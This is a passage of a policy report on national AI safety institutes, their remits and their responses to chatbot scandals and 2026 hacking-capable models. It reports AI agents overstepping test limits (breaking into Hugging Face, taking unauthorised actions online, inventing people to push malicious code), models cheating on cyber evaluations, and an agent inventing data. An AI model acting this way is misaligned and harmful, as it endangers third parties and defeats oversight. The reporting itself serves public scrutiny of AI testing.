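State officials went further. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, and other states have since sued chatbot companies. In October 2025, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind users they know to be minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Families can sue over violations. New York's law on AI companions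 took effect in November 2025.

In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general asked AI companies to let independent outsiders test chatbots for sycophantic and delusional answers before release. Pre-deployment testing is the US centre's speciality, but the attorneys general suggested academics and civil society groups as the testers. They had no power to assign work to the centre, a federal body, and they had little reason to trust it with the job, since the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

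The UK institute came closer to the subject with its research on emotional support and sycophancy, which would help anyone testing a companion app. Public worry about teenagers may have encouraged this work, but ministers have not announced that they asked for it, and it fits the institute's founding purpose.

### The European AI Office, evaluator and enforcer

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, both tests models and enforces the AI Act. When a scandal produces a new legal duty, the office may be the regulator responsible for it, so it cannot simply point to another body.

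#### Its duties for the most advanced models

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or widely used that their failures could seriously affect public health, security, fundamental rights or society across the EU. The law presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

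Most of the relevant developers have promised to follow a code of practice that explains how to do this. The code always requires them to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also lists child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples of other risks to consider. xAI signed the code's safety chapter in 2025. The AI Office could therefore in principle treat mass image abuse as a systemic risk, but companies have to show much more work on the first four dangers.

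*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, describes how the office deals with a developer. The office starts with technical discussions about compliance. If these are not enough, it can demand information or access to the model, order the company to reduce a risk, impose a fine, and restrict or recall the model. These powers began on 2 August 2026. Before then, the office depended on cooperation, much as the UK institute still does.

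#### Its other duties

The European AI Office's remit was always much wider than frontier AI. Its tasks include guidance on the whole AI Act, support for national authorities and help for European companies that want to use AI (European Commission, *European AI Office*). Since August it has also helped enforce rules that require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and deepfakes to carry a label (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the office's powers also cover the uses of AI that the Act bans.

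Since 2 December, the AI Act has also banned the sale or use of AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, or that makes child abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €700 million for a "nudification" tool and up to €300 million for neglecting the dangers of a frontier model.

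The Grok scandal is the most likely reason that the amended EU AI Act bans nudification. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025 to simplify the law, and did not include a ban. The scandal broke a few weeks later. *EU lawmakers raise pressure to crack down on AI-fueled online harm* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that on 22 January members of the European Parliament were questioning weak enforcement and raising the dangers of companion chatbots. The amendments that negotiators agreed on in May included the ban. SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures* shows that a committee had already asked for action on nudity apps, and for firm enforcement against manipulative chatbots, in autumn 2025, before the scandal.

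#### Staff by unit

The office has six units. "AI Safety" deals with the most advanced models, and "Regulation and Compliance" covers the law more generally. Judging by their names, the other four mainly promote AI research and use, for instance in robotics and health.

Only the safety unit has a published headcount. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Parliament before the new powers began that the unit had over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. So a little under a third of the office worked mainly on advanced models, and few of them would have been an obvious choice to study lonely teenagers.

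Press figures for staffing from the same summer are hard to reconcile. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 to monitor AI companies. If those were all new recruits, the monitoring staff roughly doubled. But the numbers are so close that Fortune may have been describing much the same team.

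Outside experts think the EU AI Office is too small even for its frontier duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has struggled to recruit, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in 2025 that at least two employees had left for the UK institute. The office's €46.5 million was less than half of what the UK institute started with.

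#### Whether its priorities changed

Concerns about image abuse and child safety have changed the legal texts and created work. The Commission has drafted guidelines on the nudification ban, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) notes that the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027. Somebody has to read the replies, settle the wording and answer questions from companies and national authorities.

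More cases may follow from the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, writes that companion chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would also cover many general chatbots. Roeingh asks how a company can test for a harm that may appear only after months of use. Evaluators do not yet have a good answer, and a regulator would need one to check compliance.

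The office's enforcement has nonetheless concentrated on advanced models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Act's first real test, which concerned frontier laboratories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since.

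The same newsletter contains a small sign of competition between the two subjects. When the AI Act's advisory forum met on 16 November, its members discussed whether to advise on AI companions or on AI agents. Choosing companions would not take any engineers off frontier testing, because the forum consists of outside organisations. The ban has applied for only three days, so the lack of published cases under it means little.

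How the office divides the new work will matter more than the ban. If the compliance unit's lawyers handle nudification and the safety unit keeps its engineers, the office will have broadened its work without drifting away from frontier risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening without headcounts for both units over time.

### Does a regulator shield an institute?

These cases suggest why so few scandals reach the institutes. A minister who faces angry questions can point to a regulator's investigation if a regulator already covers the harm, but otherwise looks for a public body with "AI" in its name. On this view, a strong online safety regulator protects an institute's work on frontier risks without either body intending it.

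| Case | Who could act under existing law | Public task for the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Grok images, UK | Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office | None found |
| Grok images, India | IT ministry | None found |
| Grok images, Australia | eSafety Commissioner | None found, but the institute was barely running |
| Grok images, EU | European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | A new ban for the AI Office to help enforce |
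| Teenagers and chatbots, US | Federal Trade Commission, states and courts | None found |
| Grok images, Canada | Privacy Commissioner | None found |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada | No regulator for chatbot safety | Review of OpenAI's protocols |

Canada is the most useful comparison because it had both kinds of case within a few weeks. In January 2026, its privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation of X to cover Grok's images, and the Canadian institute published nothing about them. In March, the AI minister turned to the institute over why OpenAI had not called the police, and no regulator was responsible for chatbots. The country and the minister were the same in both cases, so neither can explain why the institute's role differed.

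That is still a single case of an institute being brought in, and the shooting differed from the image scandal in other ways. Eight people had died, and the relevant facts were inside OpenAI, whereas anyone could see what Grok was doing by opening X. A minister may need technical experts more when a company holds the evidence, but a regulator with the right powers can get that evidence too. Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information in the week after it opened its case, while the Canadian institute had to negotiate.

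Another explanation is that ministers did not involve the institutes because their staff lacked the skills. This is somewhat plausible in Brussels, where the safety unit consists mostly of technical staff, many of whom know cybersecurity best, but it fits the other cases badly. The UK institute received no public task even though it had worked on AI-generated child abuse material. Lack of known expertise in police referrals did not stop the Canadian institute from receiving a task. Journalists also tested whether Grok would digitally undress people in images, which takes little expertise.

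An institute's skills may determine what work it volunteers for. A team of hackers and biologists will seldom propose a study of image abuse. But a minister can request one whether or not the team is enthusiastic, so a lack of skills gives an institute little protection against such requests.

The shield explanation fits the standalone Grok app less well. Ofcom could not investigate the illegal images people made there, which left the UK with a gap much like Canada's. The UK also had an institute whose remit included child sexual abuse. British ministers responded by looking at changes to the law. Perhaps a regulator can act as a shield without jurisdiction over the exact product, as long as ministers can plausibly promise to extend its powers, an option Canada lacked because it had no online safety regulator.

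Having a regulator on the case also seems to keep it away from the institute when the regulator is slow. Ofcom and the European Commission have each spent more than ten months on Grok without a finding, yet British ministers have not publicly turned to the institute. An open investigation lets ministers say the matter is being dealt with, and gives them a reason not to commission a second inquiry that might prejudice the first.

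In the EU, the AI Office both tests frontier models and enforces rules, so the demand for action on image abuse became one of its permanent duties. No institute without enforcement powers has had to accept such a duty. But different parts of the Commission handle the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, so the investigation of X did not have to occupy the people who test frontier models. This division gave the office some of the protection that institutes elsewhere get from having a separate regulator.

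Canada may soon provide a better test of whether the minister turns to the institute because there is no regulator. If so, and if Parliament creates the proposed Digital Safety Commission, later chatbot scandals should go to the commission. If the minister still calls on the institute first, habit or the institute's reputation for expertise would be a better explanation than the lack of a regulator.

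## The 2026 incidents with hacking-capable models

The Grok images and the teenagers' deaths barely changed the institutes' work. But in 2026, AI agents began breaking into real computer systems during tests that went wrong, which is close to the danger governments founded the institutes to study. These incidents pushed the UK institute further toward frontier risk. The US centre tested at least one of the disputed models, but more senior officials decided what to do about them.

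### April to September 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the company considered the model too powerful for general release. The UK institute soon confirmed that Mythos could carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network without human help.

By mid-June the US government had restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Britain wanted an exemption, but White House officials signalled there was "zero chance" of one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was held up next. Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) reports that the company planned to release the series on 9 July.

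Also in July, agents went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. Two models being tested took part, and OpenAI paused some of its model development for two weeks, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model with 'stronger safeguards' after hack* (2026).

In August OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach.

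On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, all found during training or evaluation. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour* (2026), one agent put a file on the public internet without asking its user, to have an online source to cite. Another model told itself to invent missing data. These cases were much less serious than the July breach, and some were closer to ordinary cheating than to hacking.

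OpenAI also promised to publish such reports regularly, as Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes. These would regularly give ministers frontier incidents to react to, much as complaints bring everyday harms to their attention. But OpenAI would decide what to include, and it took about three months to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

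### Who decided in Washington

The Commerce Department formally blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president. They included White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and former White House AI adviser David Sacks.

The US centre is part of the same department, but Transformer found that it played only a peripheral role in the block and in the delay and approval of GPT-5.6. Politico named seven officials who took part in the first discussions about Mythos, and none of them worked at the centre. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

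The centre's findings may have mattered more in private than Transformer's sources knew. Still, the episode fits the theory of punctuated equilibrium, because Mythos brought the centre's subject to the attention of the president's closest advisers, who then made the decisions themselves. A prominent frontier incident can make an institute's subject more important without giving the institute more influence.

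That may be changing. Transformer reported in July that the centre would have a "crucial" part in the administration's voluntary standards for AI models. Its staff also report informally to the White House, which could give them more say. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also covers this arrangement. Neither development changed the centre's official mandate, which already included cybersecurity.

### The UK institute's cyber tests

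The UK institute measures hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In 2026, models completed all three ranges in the table.

| Range | What it simulates | Full successes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | April: Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs. May: a newer version, 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network that includes industrial control systems | May: the newer version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs |
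| Zero Energy | A hardened company network | Reported in December: GPT-6 Astra, all 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra, all 12 |

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a hacking test that runs from first exploring a network to taking it over. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The institute estimates that all 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. Mythos also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, a level that no model could manage before April 2025.

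Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, vulnerable businesses once it had some access to their networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. It planned to find out by testing the model on harder simulated networks.

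Meanwhile, the institute's forecasts were going out of date. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut this to 4.7 months. Abilities would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster estimate. It was not clear in May whether the two models' results were the start of a new trend or a single jump.

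The institute meant Zero Energy to be a range that would last. Its staff and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

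The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

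The December result has limits too. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help. There was again no security team to detect the intruder, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly adds that the test does not show that anyone could use the public version to break into a real company. But these limits do not explain the difference between OpenAI's models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so in about four months its best result on this range went from failing every attempt to succeeding on every attempt.

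The result also affects how the institute must divide its staff. At the median costs, all 23 successful runs together would have cost less than $7,000, which is trivial for a body with £66 million a year. The main expense was five months of work by specialists, who now need to build something harder. Each new generation of models could therefore take up more of the institute's best engineers' time, even if ministers never change its mandate.

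### An incident during the institute's own tests

The AI Security Institute also caused an incident in late July. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes an exercise in which seven models worked on two cyber ranges over 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
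|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went wrong in this way. That rate isn't a reliable guide to other settings, because most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

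Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as it often did to measure a model's full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where the task was set up properly. The activity began on 25 July. The security team noticed it through general monitoring on 28 July and shut down all the runs within an hour.

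Critics responded quickly. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". An Australian newspaper, the Shepparton News, carried a report that the case showed the "lax state of safeguards" in agent testing. Kahn (2026) argued in *A troubling rogue AI incident* that the institute needs far more scrutiny, given how much developers and other governments rely on it. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

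This incident was probably not a stunt, because the report embarrassed the government body that published it. Kahn's criticism is stronger. On 21 July, four days before the trouble began, the AI Security Institute had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Its staff therefore knew that agents broke the rules of these tests, yet they gave them open internet access and did not watch them as they worked. The institute conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider a risk it had accepted with weaker models.

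To its credit, the institute published a detailed account within a week. It promised live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It also planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

These changes took staff time, but they also led to research on loss of control that grew out of a failure in cyber testing. In September the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. In October it analysed why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

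That summer, Burnham also abolished the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, closer to the centre of government. Kahn expects de Zoete to have more influence than his predecessors, partly because of the move. There is no evidence that the incidents caused the move, which was part of a wider reorganisation.

### The request to test in America first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, quotes a senior official who said this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies.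 A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only a group of American organisations had access for now. But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so an American review did not always prevent British testing, although it could leave less time for it.

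That time is already short. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it. If an American review had taken another ten days, OpenAI would have had to delay the launch or release the model without the British results. This could also hurt American users, because the UK institute has found vulnerabilities in American models and given developers a chance to fix them.

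The White House had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days before that report, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that early access resumed, at least at OpenAI.

The seventeen-day block was too short to change the institute's work, but a longer one could have done so without any minister deciding it. Evaluators need unreleased models for much of their frontier testing, while they can study sycophancy, fraud or emotional reliance with products already on sale. An institute that lost early access for a year would probably do more of that work and test more open-weight models.

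### The same skills can cause everyday or catastrophic harm

A cyberattack can disable a power grid or wipe out a dental practice's appointment book, and the attacker may use many of the same skills in both cases. Whether the harm is everyday or catastrophic depends mostly on the target, its defences and the number of simultaneous attacks.

The UK institute's ranges fall at different points on this scale. The April success on The Last Ones was mainly a warning about everyday harm, since small organisations with weak defences lose payroll files and patient records to criminals. Cooling Tower is closer to catastrophic risk because it involves industrial control systems, which run physical equipment. Zero Energy tests whether good defences still stop a model, which matters to hospitals as well as defence ministries.

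Many attacks can also add up to a catastrophe even if none would count as one by itself. At $168 a run, a thousand runs would cost $168,000. Real networks would probably be harder to take over than an undefended simulation, so an attacker would need more attempts. But if even a tenth of the thousand runs succeeded, each against a different hospital on the same day, 100 hospitals would be in trouble at once.

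The two categories also overlap because an attack may have no human attacker. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face by going beyond what the company intended. The cause was a loss-of-control problem, but the result for Hugging Face was a data security breach like one a criminal might cause. After the Mythos test, the institute advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs, which help against both human criminals and AI agents.

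The label "cyber" is therefore as ambiguous as "security". In an annual report, it could cover either a tool that helps small businesses spot fraudulent invoices or a test of whether an agent can take over a water company's controls.

### Has cyber work crowded out other research?

The table compares the work the institute published on its blog before and after Mythos. Each period is roughly six and a half months long, and the second starts with the Mythos evaluation in April. The categories are the same as in the earlier count of the institute's posts.

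| Main subject of post | October 2025 to early April 2026 | Mid-April to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 3 | 6 |
| Loss of control | 6 | 9 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 2 |
| Safeguards against misuse and attacks on models | 2 | 0 |
| Everyday harms and effects on society | 6 | 2 |
| Methods, tools, partnerships and mixed subjects | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | **25** | **29** |

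Posts about cyberattacks doubled, but posts about loss of control and about biology also increased, so there is no sign in them that cyber work displaced either topic. The clearest drop was in posts about everyday harms, which fell from six to two.

The result for loss of control depends on how the posts are classified. Four of the nine later posts came out of cyber tests: the one on cheating, the incident report, the October analysis of that incident and the simulations with GPT-6 Astra. If all four counted as cyber work, cyber would have ten posts and loss of control five, one fewer than before. But these four posts are about whether agents stay within their instructions, the central question in loss-of-control research, so the same experiments served both fields.

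It is harder to judge how many people work on biology. Both posts appeared on 26 October and dealt with AI tools for biology, so they show only that the work continued.

The fall in posts about everyday harms could be partly chance. If the eight posts had been distributed at random among all 54, at least six would have been in the earlier period about one time in twelve. Publication also lags behind the work, so a large social survey begun this summer might not be published until next year.

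Even so, staff may have less time for such work. Within a few months, they had to build new ranges, repair their test environment and audit old evaluations. Koopman reports that several employees had been signed off with stress. The institute has not said whether anyone moved from societal research to cyber testing, and different people run the surveys and build the simulated networks. Managers can redirect their own attention and new posts more easily than existing researchers, so any crowding out of societal research would probably show up first in which vacancies the institute fills.

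No similar comparison is possible for the US centre, because a gap in its output could result from either the June halt to its assessments or a change in its work.

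## Should the remit be narrow or broad?

After the Mythos evaluation, the UK institute published fewer posts about everyday harms and more about frontier risks. Whether that is a loss depends on what a safety institute is for. Supporters of a narrow remit want it to work on catastrophic risk and leave other problems to the rest of government. Supporters of a broad remit want it to study everyday harms as well, and often the products that companies build on frontier models. Many people want something in between. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, for example, recommends that the US body concentrate on the latest frontier models but cover harms to public safety as well as national security.

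### Arguments for a narrow remit

Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and governments find it hard to hire them. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that far more people are working to advance AI than to prevent a catastrophe. He adds that Britain's security clearance process can keep experts who are new to the country out of classified work. Pay is a major obstacle in the United States. Mahmood (2026) writes in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, that most federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. Mahmood puts the US centre's full-time staff at 20 to 30, with "more missions than people". If those staff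 spend a month on fraud, hardly anyone else in government can do the work they put aside.

But a psychologist who studies emotional reliance on chatbots cannot design a test for nerve agents, so dismissing the psychologist saves a salary but does not fill the need for a chemist. Narrowing the remit therefore helps most when an institute is short of money, as in Australia, and much less when it has money but cannot find recruits. A remit can also be narrow in name only. Mahmood wants the US centre to have a focused mission but gives it four roles, including technical support for American AI exports and opposition to foreign regulation. Those two roles could take up as much of the testers' time as a study of scams.

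Another argument, the fire-alarm problem, is that disasters that have not happened have no victims to complain to a minister. The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument for cyberattacks and loss of control, but none involved a pathogen, so a minister who funds whatever was last in the news would still neglect biology. Ministers do not always behave that way, though, as the British government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab without waiting for an outbreak.

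Developers and security agencies may also share more information with an institute that has a narrow remit. Mahmood wants American companies to send the US centre confidential reports on where AI is heading, and the centre to work with the intelligence agencies on sharing information about threats. A company would probably be warier of sending such reports if the same staff were also checking its products for discrimination. Araujo and colleagues describe the institutes' closeness to industry as productive but warn that it might affect the institutes' impartiality.

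The UK institute's early experience counts against this argument. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) relayed reports that three of the four major developers had not given the UK institute the early access it requested to their newest models. Nearly everything the UK institute had published by then concerned frontier risks, so a narrow focus was not enough to get access. Companies probably worry more about whether a body can penalise them than about how many subjects it covers.

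Supporters of a narrow remit also point out that regulators already deal with most everyday harms, whereas few countries have a regulator for frontier models. An institute may therefore add most where nobody else is working. This argument is weaker where regulators are poorly equipped, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that those in Britain need much more money, AI expertise and power. A regulator may have the right to demand a chatbot's records but employ nobody who can interpret them. An institute could lend it an engineer for a few weeks and charge for the time. This would widen a narrow remit only slightly, and the regulator would still be responsible for the problem.

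The last argument is political: a body that avoids work on bias and emotional harm gives politicians fewer reasons to attack it. Mahmood wants Congress to bar the US centre from work on diversity, equity and inclusion, for fear that a future administration will impose it. Mahmood concedes that the centre has done no such work, but cites a 2023 NIST framework that dealt with "harmful biases" and a 2024 presidential memorandum that included discrimination among the subjects for voluntary testing. Emotional harm is also contested. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, calls it "a highly partisan issue" in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025).

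The US centre avoided them, yet it was still renamed twice and had a director removed. A legal ban would also be hard to apply. A model that recognises skin cancer well on pale skin and badly on dark skin is a faulty medical product, but under a ban an evaluator might have to consult a lawyer before reporting the fault.

### Arguments for a broad remit

Everyday harms are certain, and officials can often measure them. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, points to voice cloning, nudify apps and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. Governments can count fraud reports before and after a new programme to see whether it helped, but they can't do this for a disaster that has never occurred.

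However, an uncertain harm can matter more than a certain one. Suppose scams with cloned voices will certainly cost 20,000 people their savings next year, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that an AI-assisted epidemic will kill 10 million that year. On average, that is 10,000 deaths, which most people would consider worse than the scams. If the chance is one in a million, the average is only 10 deaths. Existing evidence cannot show which probability is closer to the truth, or how much testing would reduce the risk. Much of the disagreement about the remit is about how far a government should act on such guesses.

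A stronger argument for breadth is that the same weakness can cause both kinds of harm, so an institute that tests for it once learns about both. Wallich describes the "lethal trifecta", security researchers' term for an AI system that can see sensitive data, reads material from untrusted sources and can act on other systems. An attacker who hides instructions in an email to such a system might steal a customer's identity documents or get into a ministry's systems.

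This works for safeguards and AI agents, but not for all everyday harms. A hiring model can mark down women, or a lonely user can become dependent on a chatbot, without anyone bypassing a safeguard. The overlap is a good reason for an institute to look for shared weaknesses and report them to every regulator concerned, but it does not justify a permanent team for each harm.

The Ada Lovelace Institute made a fuller case for breadth in 2024, based partly on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations. It argued that nobody can judge a system's safety "in a vacuum". Engineers testing a car engine have a good idea of the conditions it will run in, but companies may put the same language model into a homework app and a benefits office. Developers can also train a model on the test questions or change a product after the test, so the version the public gets may behave differently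 from the one evaluators saw.

The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore proposed a very different kind of institute, whose staff would work with sector regulators to test AI products where people use them, and not only frontier AI. New laws would let the new institute demand models, training data and documents, including estimates of energy use and information on labour practices. It and the regulators could also block unsafe products, such as voice-cloning systems that enable fraud. The proposal followed the example of medicine, where a company cannot sell a drug until a regulator approves it. Established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that industry might have to pay fees or levies.

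The main difficulty with testing models in each product is scale. Ten frontier models in 50 kinds of product make 500 combinations, and any update could require another round of tests. An institute with a hundred technical staff could cover only a few of them, and the sector regulators would know better which to choose. Some abilities are also dangerous in any setting. If a model can take over a hardened network, evaluators can warn its developer without knowing whether a bank or a school will buy it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Testing a model apart from its use misses much of the risk, as the Ada Lovelace Institute argued, but it can reveal some of the worst dangers before the public is exposed to them.

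Public support may also depend on a broad remit. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* (2024) reported concerns that the institutes' narrow focus on "safety" was sidelining other harms. Voters may not want to keep paying for a body that has nothing to tell them about the chatbot their child uses. But so far, the institutes' budgets have depended much more on ministers than on voters. Public support would matter more in a budget crisis, when ministers look for programmes to cut that few people would miss.

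Another worry is that a body focused on "security" will end up serving the state or its industries. The Center for AI Policy made part of this case when the UK institute changed its name. The group noted that "security" usually implies an attacker, whereas "safety" also covers machines that fail by themselves, such as AI that malfunctions in a power grid, a financial market or a war. It argued that an institute that looks only for misuse is like an airline that checks the pilot and ignores the aeroplane. It also linked the new name to a growing tendency to treat technology as a form of national power.

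The criticism was mostly wrong as a prediction about Britain, because the institute kept loss of control in its remit and has done more work on it since. It fits the United States better, where the centre's mandate omits loss of control but includes defending American companies against foreign rules. A broad remit would not necessarily prevent this, since institutes with broad remits, such as South Korea's, have also promised not to get in the way of domestic industry. The Center for AI Policy wanted the American institute to cover misuse and technical failures, but it did not ask for much work on everyday harms and called the merit of preventing bias debatable.

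### FEMA and the displacement claim

Supporters of both narrow and broad remits fear that a body with two jobs will neglect one. The AI institutes are too young to show whether this happens over a decade, but the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is old enough. President Jimmy Carter created it in the late 1970s to combine scattered disaster programmes. In March 2003 it joined the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress had created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than 1,300 people in August 2005, FEMA's response was slow and ineffective.

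Many observers blamed FEMA's failure during Hurricane Katrina on its merger into the Department of Homeland Security. In *FEMA, DHS, and Katrina*, Weitz (2006) summarised their view that FEMA had given too little attention and money to natural disasters after joining a department focused on terrorism. *Reassessing FEMA and Its Role* attributed the failure to an obsession with counterterrorism and skewed budgets, along with poor organisation and management.

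Investigators found much to support the critics. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006) concluded that preparation for terrorism had "overshadowed" preparation for natural hazards. Only two of the 15 national planning scenarios involved natural disasters, although natural hazards had caused all 91 federal disaster and emergency declarations in the Gulf Coast region over the previous ten years. The House select committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) records that New Orleans's homeland security director had asked to buy cheap aluminium boats for flood rescues. The city's grant was for preparing against weapons of mass destruction, and officials refused the request.

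The figures for federal preparedness grants are less clear. The inspector general's staff wrote that funding for "all-hazards" grants, which states could use for natural disasters, had decreased, but two pages later they wrote that it had not. Their chart supports the second statement, at least from 2002.

| Fiscal year | All-hazards grants | Terrorism grants | All-hazards share |
|---|---|---|---|
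| 2002 | $538 million | $403 million | 57% |
| 2003 | $918 million | $2,500 million | 27% |
| 2004 | $1,000 million | $2,925 million | 25% |
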